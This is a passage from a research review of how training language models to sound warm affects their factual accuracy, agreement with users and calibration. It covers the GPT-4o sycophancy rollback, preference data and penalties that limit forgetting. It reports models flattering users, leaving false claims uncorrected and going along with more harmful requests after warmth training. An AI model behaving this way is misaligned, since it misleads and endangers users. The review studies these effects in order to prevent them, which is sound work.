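The researchers concluded that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That holds for Anthropic's data and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. It doesn't hold for Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on responses, because the preference there was strongest for claims that deserved correction.

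Both studies found that people somewhat prefer agreeable responses, but their conclusions differ on how much this matters. A weak preference in the data can become strong in the model. In Anthropic's data, leaving out ties, people preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time. If two replies started out equally likely and differed only in agreement, the collapse formula at $\beta = 0.1$ implies that the trained model would choose the more agreeable one 97% of the time. Real responses differ in many other ways, so this is an upper limit on the effect the data might have. The Meta team didn't train a model on the preference data, which would have tested the effect directly. They also acknowledge that data full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

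The researchers did find pressure towards agreement in the written instructions for AI judges, which developers increasingly use instead of human raters. They picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

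They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on these instructions, and on opposite versions that played each value down. The models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasised the value, 36.9% when it played the value down and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, but emphasising them raised the rate only 2 points above neutral, even though they were chosen to maximise the effect. With 20 random values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

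The study's largest effect came from placing a short profile of the user before the question, not from training. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, and by 21 points in GPT-4o mini.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A reward based on approval has caused trouble in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the product's GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

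In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated evaluations and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

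This is good evidence that user approval can push a model towards flattery, because the company could see its own training process. It is weaker evidence about any one signal, since the company made several changes at once. It also doesn't bear directly on calibration, because a model can flatter its users without becoming more confident about facts. When Sahoo rewarded a model for both agreement and confident wording, its calibration on multiple-choice questions barely changed.

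### Rewarding empathy directly

Ibrahim and colleagues made models warm by supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 prompts from emotional conversations. Another AI model judged how well each response understood the user, how warmly it was worded and whether it met the user's unspoken need. A secondary part of the reward covered general quality, including accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against.

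After 500 steps, the model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%, and its belief honesty score fell from 26% to 20%. TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores stayed the same, and MedQA rose by 2 points.

The loss on TriviaQA is about twice the sampling error for 500 questions, so it is probably real. The honesty test had only 125 items, and a 6-point change there could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, as it was a single run on one model. It also lacked a control like the one that made their fine-tuning experiment useful. Here, that would be a model trained on the same prompts with a reward that ignored empathy. Without one, the lost accuracy could come from rewarding empathy or from any reinforcement learning on emotional conversations. They didn't measure confidence, so it is unknown whether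 the model became less sure as it got more answers wrong.

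## Which constraints during training protect facts and calibration?

Penalties that keep a model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy protected facts better than penalties on its weights in the one study that compared several of each. A model can keep its facts and still be poorly calibrated, and calibration seems to need its own training target. Most of these experiments taught new facts or skills rather than a tone. Most of the models trained to sound warm lost accuracy even though their developers used LoRA, which is one of these constraints.

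### Limiting changes to the weights

The simplest constraint adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their old values:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_k (\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the training replies, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Weight decay, standard in most training, is similar but pulls the weights towards zero.

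A plain squared penalty treats every weight as equally important. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, charges more for moving the weights that matter most to earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_k$ comes from the Fisher information and measures how strongly the model's predictions on old data respond to weight $k$. If $F$ is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a penalty of this form as an approximation to the KL divergence between the old and new models on old data, so EWC indirectly limits how much the model's outputs on that data change.

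LoRA restricts the form of the change instead of its size, since it can only add a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix. Freezing is stricter because it leaves some parts of the network unchanged. Developers might train only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts.

### Limiting changes to the outputs

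Other methods let the weights move freely but penalise changes in what the model predicts. They measure the change with KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

With the KL penalty used in RLHF, the model $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. This penalty is largest when the new model favours outputs that the old one considered unlikely.

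Self-distillation adds a similar term to supervised fine-tuning:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The frozen earlier copy supplies $p_{\text{old}}$, its next-token probabilities at every position in the training text. With the two distributions in this order, the penalty is largest when the new model gives low probability to outputs that were likely under the old copy.

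### Self-distillation kept the most facts while learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared these methods on the mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts that had caused forgetting in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one epoch to teach it the question format, froze a copy, and then trained the model on the full mixture. They couldn't calculate $F_k$ from the model's pretraining data, so they used a sample of the known facts. The table gives the best result for each penalty and for LoRA. Accuracy on held-out facts had peaked at about 93%.

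| Method | Accuracy on held-out facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Squared penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

A stricter weight penalty didn't help much. With a much larger $\lambda$, EWC kept 86.9% of the held-out facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

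Training only the attention layers kept the most held-out facts because it stopped the model from learning new ones. That would be a drawback for developers who want to update a model's knowledge, but not for those who only want to change its tone. This method may not work in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, training all the attention layers still caused forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only a single type of attention matrix to prevent it. Self-distillation did work in these models, keeping accuracy at about 95%, compared with 85% to 86% for ordinary SFT.

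A further test, closer to ordinary chat training, used 15,000 examples from Alpaca. AlpacaEval measured the quality of the replies by having another model compare each one with a reference answer.

| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | AlpacaEval: replies preferred | Final accuracy on held-out facts | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
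| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

Encouragingly, the constrained models learned to write better replies while keeping their facts. But the test had only 229 factual questions, so the gap between self-distillation and ordinary SFT is about 13 answers. Ordinary SFT reached the highest score in the last column, 86.9%, after three epochs, and neither constrained model matched it. Stopping ordinary SFT then would have protected the facts just as well, but a developer would need a factual test to know when to stop.

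### Why limiting outputs can work better

In Kaplan and colleagues' associative-memory model, a new fact mostly damages old facts about similar subjects. A squared penalty on weight changes can't target that damage, because learning about a realistic place name changes the weights by about as much as learning about a random identifier. The damage appears in the scores of competing answers, which a KL penalty acts on directly.

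Kaplan and colleagues tested this by applying the penalty to only part of the output. Applying it to just the 76 tokens that were most likely under the old copy at each position cut forgetting to about 3 points, matching the full penalty. Applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as ordinary SFT. A squared weight penalty of matched strength also left it near 10. The benefit therefore came from holding the plausible answers steady, not from slowing training in general.

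Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern when they compared how well different measures of change predict forgetting. They trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothes. KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The total change in the weights explained 34%, and a Fisher-weighted version, similar to EWC's penalty, explained 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

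Both studies measured KL divergence on the new training data, which is convenient but risky. Self-distillation included no check on the model's answers about the held-out facts, but it protected those facts because the training data contained similar questions. Luo and colleagues argue that a penalty on new data prevents forgetting only if the new data resembles the old. When they used reinforcement learning to teach vision-language models a series of quite different tasks, the usual KL penalty slowed learning without preventing forgetting.

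### What LoRA did and didn't prevent

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics. After instruction tuning on code, the model averaged 0.509 on three tests of common sense and school science with LoRA at rank 64, and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA model also learned less, solving 42% of programming problems after four epochs, while the fully fine-tuned model reached 50% at its best. At rank 256, LoRA learned as much code as full fine-tuning, but when trained on mathematics at that rank, it forgot almost as much.

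*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't fully explain the difference. At high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still caused a substantial loss, and that an EWC-like penalty on the LoRA weights recovered about 4 points.

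The warmth studies show how limited LoRA's protection is. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their four open models with LoRA, yet three of them lost more accuracy on plain questions than GPT-4o, whose training could change all its weights. GPT-4o is a much stronger model, so this doesn't mean full fine-tuning is safer. Shi and colleagues also used LoRA, and even their neutral models lost accuracy.

One reason may be that conversational style is easy to learn with LoRA. When Biderman and colleagues trained models on a general mixture of instructions and chats, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality even at low ranks. If a low-rank change can teach a friendly style, it may also be able to teach the habit of leaving mistakes uncorrected.

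### Training on the model's own answers

Another way to keep a model close to its original behaviour is on-policy training, in which the model learns from replies it writes itself during training. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, while ordinary SFT uses replies written by people or other models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science and tool use. With reinforcement learning, its scores on older tests barely changed, even without a KL penalty. With SFT, those scores fell as it got better at the new task.

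They attribute this to the fact that a model can only sample replies that already have a fairly high probability, so rewarding the good ones changes it only slightly. The algorithm mattered less. In the digit experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were the correct ones closest to the original network's predictions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. It found that SFT could avoid much of the forgetting if the model being trained generated new training replies every epoch, but not if they all came from the original model.

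*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to example replies, the data developers usually have when they train for tone. Its method, SDFT, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher gets the prompt and an example reply, while the student gets only the prompt. The student writes a reply, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. In the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used, the old copy gets only the prompt and serves only as an anchor.

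SDFT improved Qwen 2.5 7B on new tasks without significantly lowering its average score on six older tests, including TruthfulQA and MMLU. Ordinary SFT lowered that average substantially. The model also learned new facts better with SDFT. It gave fully correct answers to 89% of questions about natural disasters from 2025, compared with 80% after SFT.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a reasoning model, Olmo 3 7B Think, on medical answers that included no reasoning. SFT shortened its replies from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, replies averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. This supports the suspicion that DeepSeek-R1 did worse after training on old chat logs partly because it stopped reasoning at length.

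SDFT took about four times as long as SFT. It also did worse than SFT on a 3B model, because the model was too weak to make good use of the examples.

Later work casts doubt on how much on-policy training matters. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to imitate larger ones and changed only one setting at a time. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the training replies. When training used one of the two KL directions, the models learned the new task almost as well at the lower rate. Developers should therefore try a lower learning rate before they try on-policy training.

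Luo and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can cause considerable forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that adding a KL penalty produced smaller gains and more forgetting than replaying old examples did at the same learning rate.

### Would the constraint hold back the tone too?

A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between style and content. Suppose a model opens 5% of its replies with a warm phrase, and training raises this to 90%. Counting only that choice, the KL divergence from the original model is

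$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.38$$

Now suppose the same training lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 70% to 40% and raises that of "Sydney" from 30% to 60%, so the model now gives the wrong capital. That adds only

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} \approx 0.19$$

The penalty for the new warm tone is about 12 times the penalty for the factual error, so a penalty strict enough to prevent the error could easily suppress the warmth first.

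The evidence on whether this happens is indirect. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT struggled when the model had to change how it generates text, such as by starting to write out its reasoning. Yet their models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher copy, so SDFT does allow some changes of wording. Piskorz and colleagues found that on-policy training with the KL direction used in reinforcement learning reduced how much of the larger model's style the smaller one picked up, which would be a problem if the goal were to teach that style, though it is useful if the style is unwanted.

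A general penalty may also add little. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that LoRA, or a moderate learning rate and training time, already keeps KL divergence from the base model small. The open Oxford models were trained this way, so they probably stayed close to their base models overall, but they still made more errors.

A more promising approach would be to train on warm conversations but penalize KL divergence on factual questions, including some where the user states a false belief. The tone could then change in ordinary conversation, while any drift in factual answers would raise the loss. Yi and colleagues did something similar for safety with 100 examples. The penalty could help whether the errors come from forgetting or from a habit of agreeing, because it applies to the wrong answer itself. But it would also preserve the original model's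 mistakes, and might make the tuned model's factual answers sound less warm than its other replies.

### Calibration needs its own target

The forgetting experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' confidence stayed reliable. A penalty that keeps token probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of the model should help preserve that copy's calibration, but not improve it. If the copy is an overconfident instruction-tuned model, the penalty will preserve its overconfidence.

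Another problem with SDFT is that the teacher copy has seen an example answer, so it can be much surer than the student should be. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how SDFT affects the confidence that models state. They also tested a correction in which the student attempts each question several times, and the share of correct attempts replaces the stated confidence in the training text. The table gives results before training, after SDFT and after the corrected version, in that order.

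| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, science | 31% / 49% / 50% | 0.59 / 0.49 / 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B, tool use | 65% / 68% / 71% | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.23 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 34% / 45% / 45% | 0.49 / 0.43 / 0.18 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 54% / 68% / 72% | 0.37 / 0.30 / 0.18 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in all four cases after SDFT, although they write that SDFT made overconfidence worse. Stated confidence rose every time, to 99.6% for Qwen on tool use, but accuracy rose more. The clearest harm was to Qwen's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on that task. A right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in 40% of comparisons before training but only 9% afterwards, mostly because the trained model gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

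The correction lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in every case with almost no loss of accuracy. It needs questions with checkable answers, so it wouldn't work directly on friendly conversations. Developers could, however, mix such questions into the training.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four overconfident models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. ECE fell from at least 0.14 to between 0.02 and 0.07, and accuracy rose slightly. ECE also fell on a science test that wasn't in the training data. GPT-4 chose the tuned models' replies over the originals' 46% to 62% of the time, so the training doesn't seem to have made their conversation worse.

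The method is called calibration-aware fine-tuning, but the version behind these results is ordinary SFT on the correct answer letters. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues that SFT rewards calibration on questions like those in the training data. A second version included the penalty and also trained on the text of the questions. It raised accuracy on the training subjects by 17 to 23 points, but its ECE was 0.05 to 0.10, higher than the simpler version's.

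Training with the calibration penalty alone reduced the model to random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero, so developers have to train for accuracy and calibration together. Xiao and colleagues tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions, and a model could be well calibrated on those but still sound overconfident in conversation.

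## Does changing the training data help?

Changing the training data can prevent most of the accuracy loss that fine-tuning causes, but it seems to do much less to keep a model's confidence calibrated. Developers can mix in general data, draw the training questions from the tasks that matter, vary the tone by situation, include replies that stay warm while disagreeing, or leave out facts that are new to the model. Researchers have tested mixing in general data mostly while teaching models new facts or skills, and the experiments that did train a tone didn't measure calibration.

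### Replay in InstructGPT

In replay, a model keeps training on earlier or general data while it learns something new. OpenAI used it in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built from GPT-3, which it introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF had lowered the model's scores on public language tests, so the researchers added ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. The model $\pi$ then maximised

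$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}[\ln \pi(x)]$$

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF. The third rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the method is plain PPO when $\gamma = 0$.

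The extra term gives every update a gradient that favours old abilities. In the two-weight example of gradient interference, adding the truth gradient to the tone gradient lowered both losses, even though the two gradients conflicted. InstructGPT could still learn its new task with replay. People preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

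### How much general data is enough?

Estimates run from 1% of the training mixture to more than half. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, give the low figure. At Apple, they fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, and measured forgetting by how much the loss on pretraining text rose. This formula fitted the results:

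$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1 + Bp)N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $p$ is the share of general data, $D$ the amount of fine-tuning text and $N$ the number of weights. The other letters are constants that differ for each kind of text. General data therefore reduces forgetting as much as making the model $1 + Bp$ times larger. For scientific papers, $B$ is 544 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so 1% of general data has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger, and cuts the middle term by about three-quarters. The same 1% cuts it by about half for Wikipedia and by 96% for a set of mathematics problems. The paper's summary, "prevents forgetting", is therefore a little strong for some kinds of text.

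In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) used test scores and arrived at a much higher share of general text. They trained OLMo 2 7B at Meta on a billion tokens of mathematics and general web text in various proportions. GSM8K scores rose most with little general text and a high learning rate, but MMLU scores fell. About 60% general text gave the best balance between the two.

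They also found a way to estimate this share in advance using little compute. They computed the weight change that a given mixture would produce, then checked how far they could move the model's weights in that direction before its loss on another task began to rise. A mixture with about 70% general text allowed the largest change without harming any of the tasks they checked. Developers could run the same check with warm conversations as the training data and factual questions as the other task.

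The two teams' figures differ partly because a model could lose many obscure facts with little effect on its average loss on web text. Neither team fine-tuned a model for tone, so the right share for warmth fine-tuning is unknown.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can help a model learn the new material. In models with 150 million weights, fine-tuning without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to do as well. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, replaying general chat data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%. The benefit was largest when the new material was rare in pretraining. Friendly conversation is common online, so training for tone may benefit less from replay.

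Developers who control pretraining can also introduce some of the later training data at that stage, which companies that fine-tune someone else's model can't do. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that small models forgot less of their post-training when some of the same data had already appeared in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) similarly found that replay was no substitute for showing a model data on a subject early.

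### Whose answers the model replays

The choice of replay data can matter as much as the amount. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) taught new facts from technical documents or biomedical articles to three instruction-tuned models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights. The 9,600 training questions were mixed with an equal number of replay examples. The table gives averages over the three models and two subjects.

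| What the model replayed | Average decline on five general tests | Change in MMLU | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 points | −0.4 | 15.2 points |
| Text it wrote without a prompt | 9.2 | −0.8 | 15.6 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | 7.5 | −5.3 | 15.7 |
| Its own answers to the same instructions | 3.1 | −0.9 | 15.0 |
| Its own answers, matching all token probabilities | 2.4 | −1.3 | 15.5 |

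Replaying the model's own answers prevented about 90% of the decline, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. The dataset's answers caused more than twice as much forgetting, even though the prompts and training loss were the same. In one model, SmolLM3 3B, they lowered MMLU scores by 12 points in one subject and 18 in the other.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Forgetting in Language Models* when they taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct a language for designing computer chips. Replaying another model's pretraining text during training caused more forgetting than using no replay. A KL penalty on the same text nearly eliminated forgetting. They suggest that ordinary training makes the model learn a new body of text, while the penalty only trains it to keep its predictions as they were.

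This may help explain why even Shi and colleagues' neutral models lost accuracy, since they had to learn ChatGPT's way of answering. A developer could reduce the mismatch by having the model write its own warm replies. In a related test, Shi, Kou and Zhou had each model rewrite the new answers in its own words before training on them, and the decline shrank from 28.1 points to 11.5 without any replay. Models trained with SDFT, a method that had protected older skills in Shenfeld and colleagues' own experiments, still lost 14.2 points in this test.

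Replay would probably help warm models less than these figures suggest. Most of the damage in this experiment came from models copying the short answers in their training data. Their median reply to one set of instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, which ruined their scores on tests that need a full answer. Warm models in the Oxford study wrote only slightly shorter replies than before.

Replay also can't prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model on far more text than usual, until it could learn little more. Even with replay, it couldn't improve its Spanish without losing English, while a model of the same size with less pretraining could. A change of tone presumably needs much less capacity than a language.

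Replay also has a drawback when the goal is a new tone, because the model's old answers are in its old tone. If half of the training examples are neutral and half are warm, the model has to learn when to use each tone. That could be useful if the neutral examples all answer factual questions and the warm ones all answer personal questions.

### Replay protected accuracy more than confidence

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned models on one task after another and measured both accuracy and confidence. They measured confidence by coverage, which is how often a set of plausible answers contains the right one. The set includes every option whose probability meets a threshold, which they chose for each task so that the right answer met it about 90% of the time. If they keep the old threshold after further training, coverage falls when the model gives more of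 the right answers a probability too low to meet it.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a varied sequence of tasks reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 8.3 points and its coverage by 33.1 points. The researchers then tried replay, storing 5% of the earlier examples and alternating them with the new ones. This cut the accuracy loss by 80%, to 1.7 points, but the coverage loss by only 31%, to 22.8 points. None of the nine other methods they tried for protecting accuracy did better on coverage.

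This is the closest evidence on whether replay preserves calibration, but it is indirect. Coverage is a different measure from ECE, and part of the loss in coverage may only mean that the old threshold no longer suited the model. The models were also trained on classification and multiple-choice tasks, not on a conversational style.

### Matching the data to the tasks

Shi and colleagues tested whether training for warmth does less damage when the training questions resemble the test questions. They assembled 4,803 examples on mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety, sycophancy and mental health. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and one whose tone varied by subject. The table gives each model's score before tuning, after training on uniformly warm replies and after training on varied ones, in that order. Scores are percentages, except for empathy, which GPT-4o rated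 from 1 to 5 on counselling questions.

| Test | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66 / 66 / 67 | 54 / 51 / 57 | 49 / 49 / 45 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 74 / 71 | 82 / 80 / 78 | 73 / 73 / 73 |
| MedQA | 59 / 59 / 55 | 66 / 68 / 64 | 68 / 66 / 64 |
| GSM8K | 39 / 38 / 41 | 83 / 79 / 80 | 82 / 82 / 82 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43 / 50 / 32 | 76 / 74 / 73 | 63 / 61 / 64 |
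| MASK (belief honesty) | 50 / 27 / 42 | 31 / 22 / 51 | 68 / 55 / 62 |
| Empathy | 3.47 / 3.61 / 3.57 | 3.95 / 3.56 / 3.69 | 3.55 / 3.64 / 3.58 |

On the first three tests, which measure knowledge, uniform warmth lowered scores by an average of only 0.6 points. The same models had lost 5.9 points when trained for warmth on old chat logs. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier damage came from the mismatch between chat logs and tests.

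That is plausible, but this experiment had no neutral control, and the training set differed from the chat logs in more than its subjects. Some of the data came from the training portions of GSM8K, MedQA and other sets used as tests, so the models had practised on similar questions. That practice can't explain the small losses on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which supplied no training data. But the training was much lighter, at about 150 weight updates compared with 500, and this could explain them.

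The models may also have lost less because they learned less warmth. Training on warm chat logs raised the empathy ratings of Llama and DeepSeek by 0.81 and 0.94. The new data raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen's by 0.39. Shi and colleagues blame the test, which has only 100 distinct questions, all about mental health. Warm models mostly scored higher on their other measures of empathy.

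### Varying the tone by situation

In the varied version, GPT-4o wrote direct replies to questions about mathematics, logic and law, professional ones about medicine and safety, and firm ones where a user might be wrong. It used a warm tone only for mental health, which made up about 17% of the examples.

The two versions differed most clearly in belief honesty. Uniform warmth lowered it in all three models, and the varied tone did better each time. With only 125 items, the sampling error on a difference is about 6 points, so Llama's fall is well beyond chance, while Qwen's may be noise. The varied tone did slightly worse on knowledge, losing 1.9 points on average, and Llama's programming score fell by 11 points.

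The chat-log experiment tests varied tone better because it included a neutral control. The table compares the three versions, again in the order Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek.

| Replies in the chat logs | Belief honesty | Average change on knowledge tests | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50 / 31 / 68 | | 3.47 / 3.95 / 3.55 |
| Neutral | 34 / 63 / 42 | −6.3 | 3.25 / 3.04 / 3.19 |
| Uniformly warm | 42 / 65 / 57 | −5.9 | 4.28 / 4.00 / 4.49 |
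| Varied tone | 70 / 68 / 72 | −5.8 | 3.36 / 3.16 / 3.32 |

Training on replies with varied tones made the models more honest than training on neutral replies did, by about 30 points or more in Llama and DeepSeek. It did not improve their knowledge, and it left all three models less empathetic than before tuning, even on counselling questions, where the replies were supposed to be warm.

The gain in honesty may come partly from more refusals, which can count as honest on this test. Firm and professional replies could have taught the models to refuse more often. It is also unclear whether warmth caused the drop in honesty in the task-matched experiment, since on the chat logs the warm models were at least as honest as the neutral ones.

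Firm examples did little to stop the models from agreeing with users' opinions. About 15% of the task-matched examples were firm, and Llama still sided with the user about 90% of the time, down from 96%.

A model may also learn that being warm means not correcting anyone if every correction in its training data is firm and every warm reply is a comforting one. A user who is both upset and mistaken needs comfort and correction, but such data has no examples of warm replies that do both. In the Oxford study, warm models did worst with sad users. Shi and colleagues assigned tones by source dataset and acknowledge that real questions often mix these needs.

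### Warm replies to disagreeable users

Another option is to train the model on replies that are warm but disagree with the user. For example, if a nervous user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the reply could reassure them and then say that the capital is Canberra. Such replies break the link between warmth and agreement. Rewriting ordinary chat logs to sound warmer probably produces few of them, because most users in those logs are asking for something rather than making claims.

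No published study seems to have tested warm corrections like this one. The closest is Cheung and Yang's study of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary chat logs to make the users' messages blunt and sceptical and the assistant's replies warm and calming. They compared this paired version with the Oxford style of warm rewriting, which changes only the replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model went along with before tuning, after ordinary warmth fine-tuning and after paired training, in that order.

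| Model | Direct requests | Requests using tricks or persuasion, among others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 / 56 / 28 | 88 / 82 / 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 61 / 36 / 27 | 78 / 78 / 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40 / 49 / 41 | 78 / 32 / 38 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 38 / 52 / 42 | 67 / 77 / 62 |

Paired training did better than ordinary warmth training in seven of the eight comparisons. (The paper's text reports that it did better in all eight, but the figures show Qwen doing worse on the second test.) Three of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers repeated the experiment with mental-health conversations, paired training did better in all eight.

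The scoring was crude, since it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as harmful. Calming replies may contain more apologies, which could lower the measured rate of harmful replies even if the model was no more cautious.

The tuned models scored higher than the originals on SocioT Warmth, which Shi and colleagues found matches human judgement poorly. But in Llama and Mistral, the gain was only about half the gain from ordinary warm rewriting.

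A third version of the training data, with blunt users and unchanged replies, suggests that warm replies made most of the models less safe even when the users were blunt. Three of the four models went along with fewer direct requests after this training than after paired training, which included the warm replies. For SmolLM3, the rate was 18%, compared with 42% after paired training. This conflicts with Cheung and Yang's argument that warmth weakens safety only because of what the training data contains.

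MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points after paired training. Cheung and Yang report no MMLU scores for ordinary warmth training, so it is unclear whether the pairing helped or hurt. They also did not test calibration or whether the models accepted users' factual mistakes. A model that refuses harmful requests may still accept a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

They also tested whether paired training separated the directions for warmth and compliance inside the models. The table gives the average absolute cosine similarity between the two directions.

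| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.846 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Ordinary warmth training | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Paired training | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The cosine was lower after paired training than after ordinary warmth training in three models, but by no more than 0.004, and it was higher in Qwen. In Llama, ordinary warmth training removed nearly all of the overlap, yet the version trained this way still went along with twice as many direct requests as the paired version. The overlap can't explain the difference between the two versions.

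Even Llama's high starting value is doubtful. Cheung and Yang estimated the compliance direction for all four models from requests that Llama had obeyed or refused, and it had refused only 54. They suggest this is one reason for Llama's high value, and they call the whole analysis exploratory.

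## Can calibration be repaired after training?

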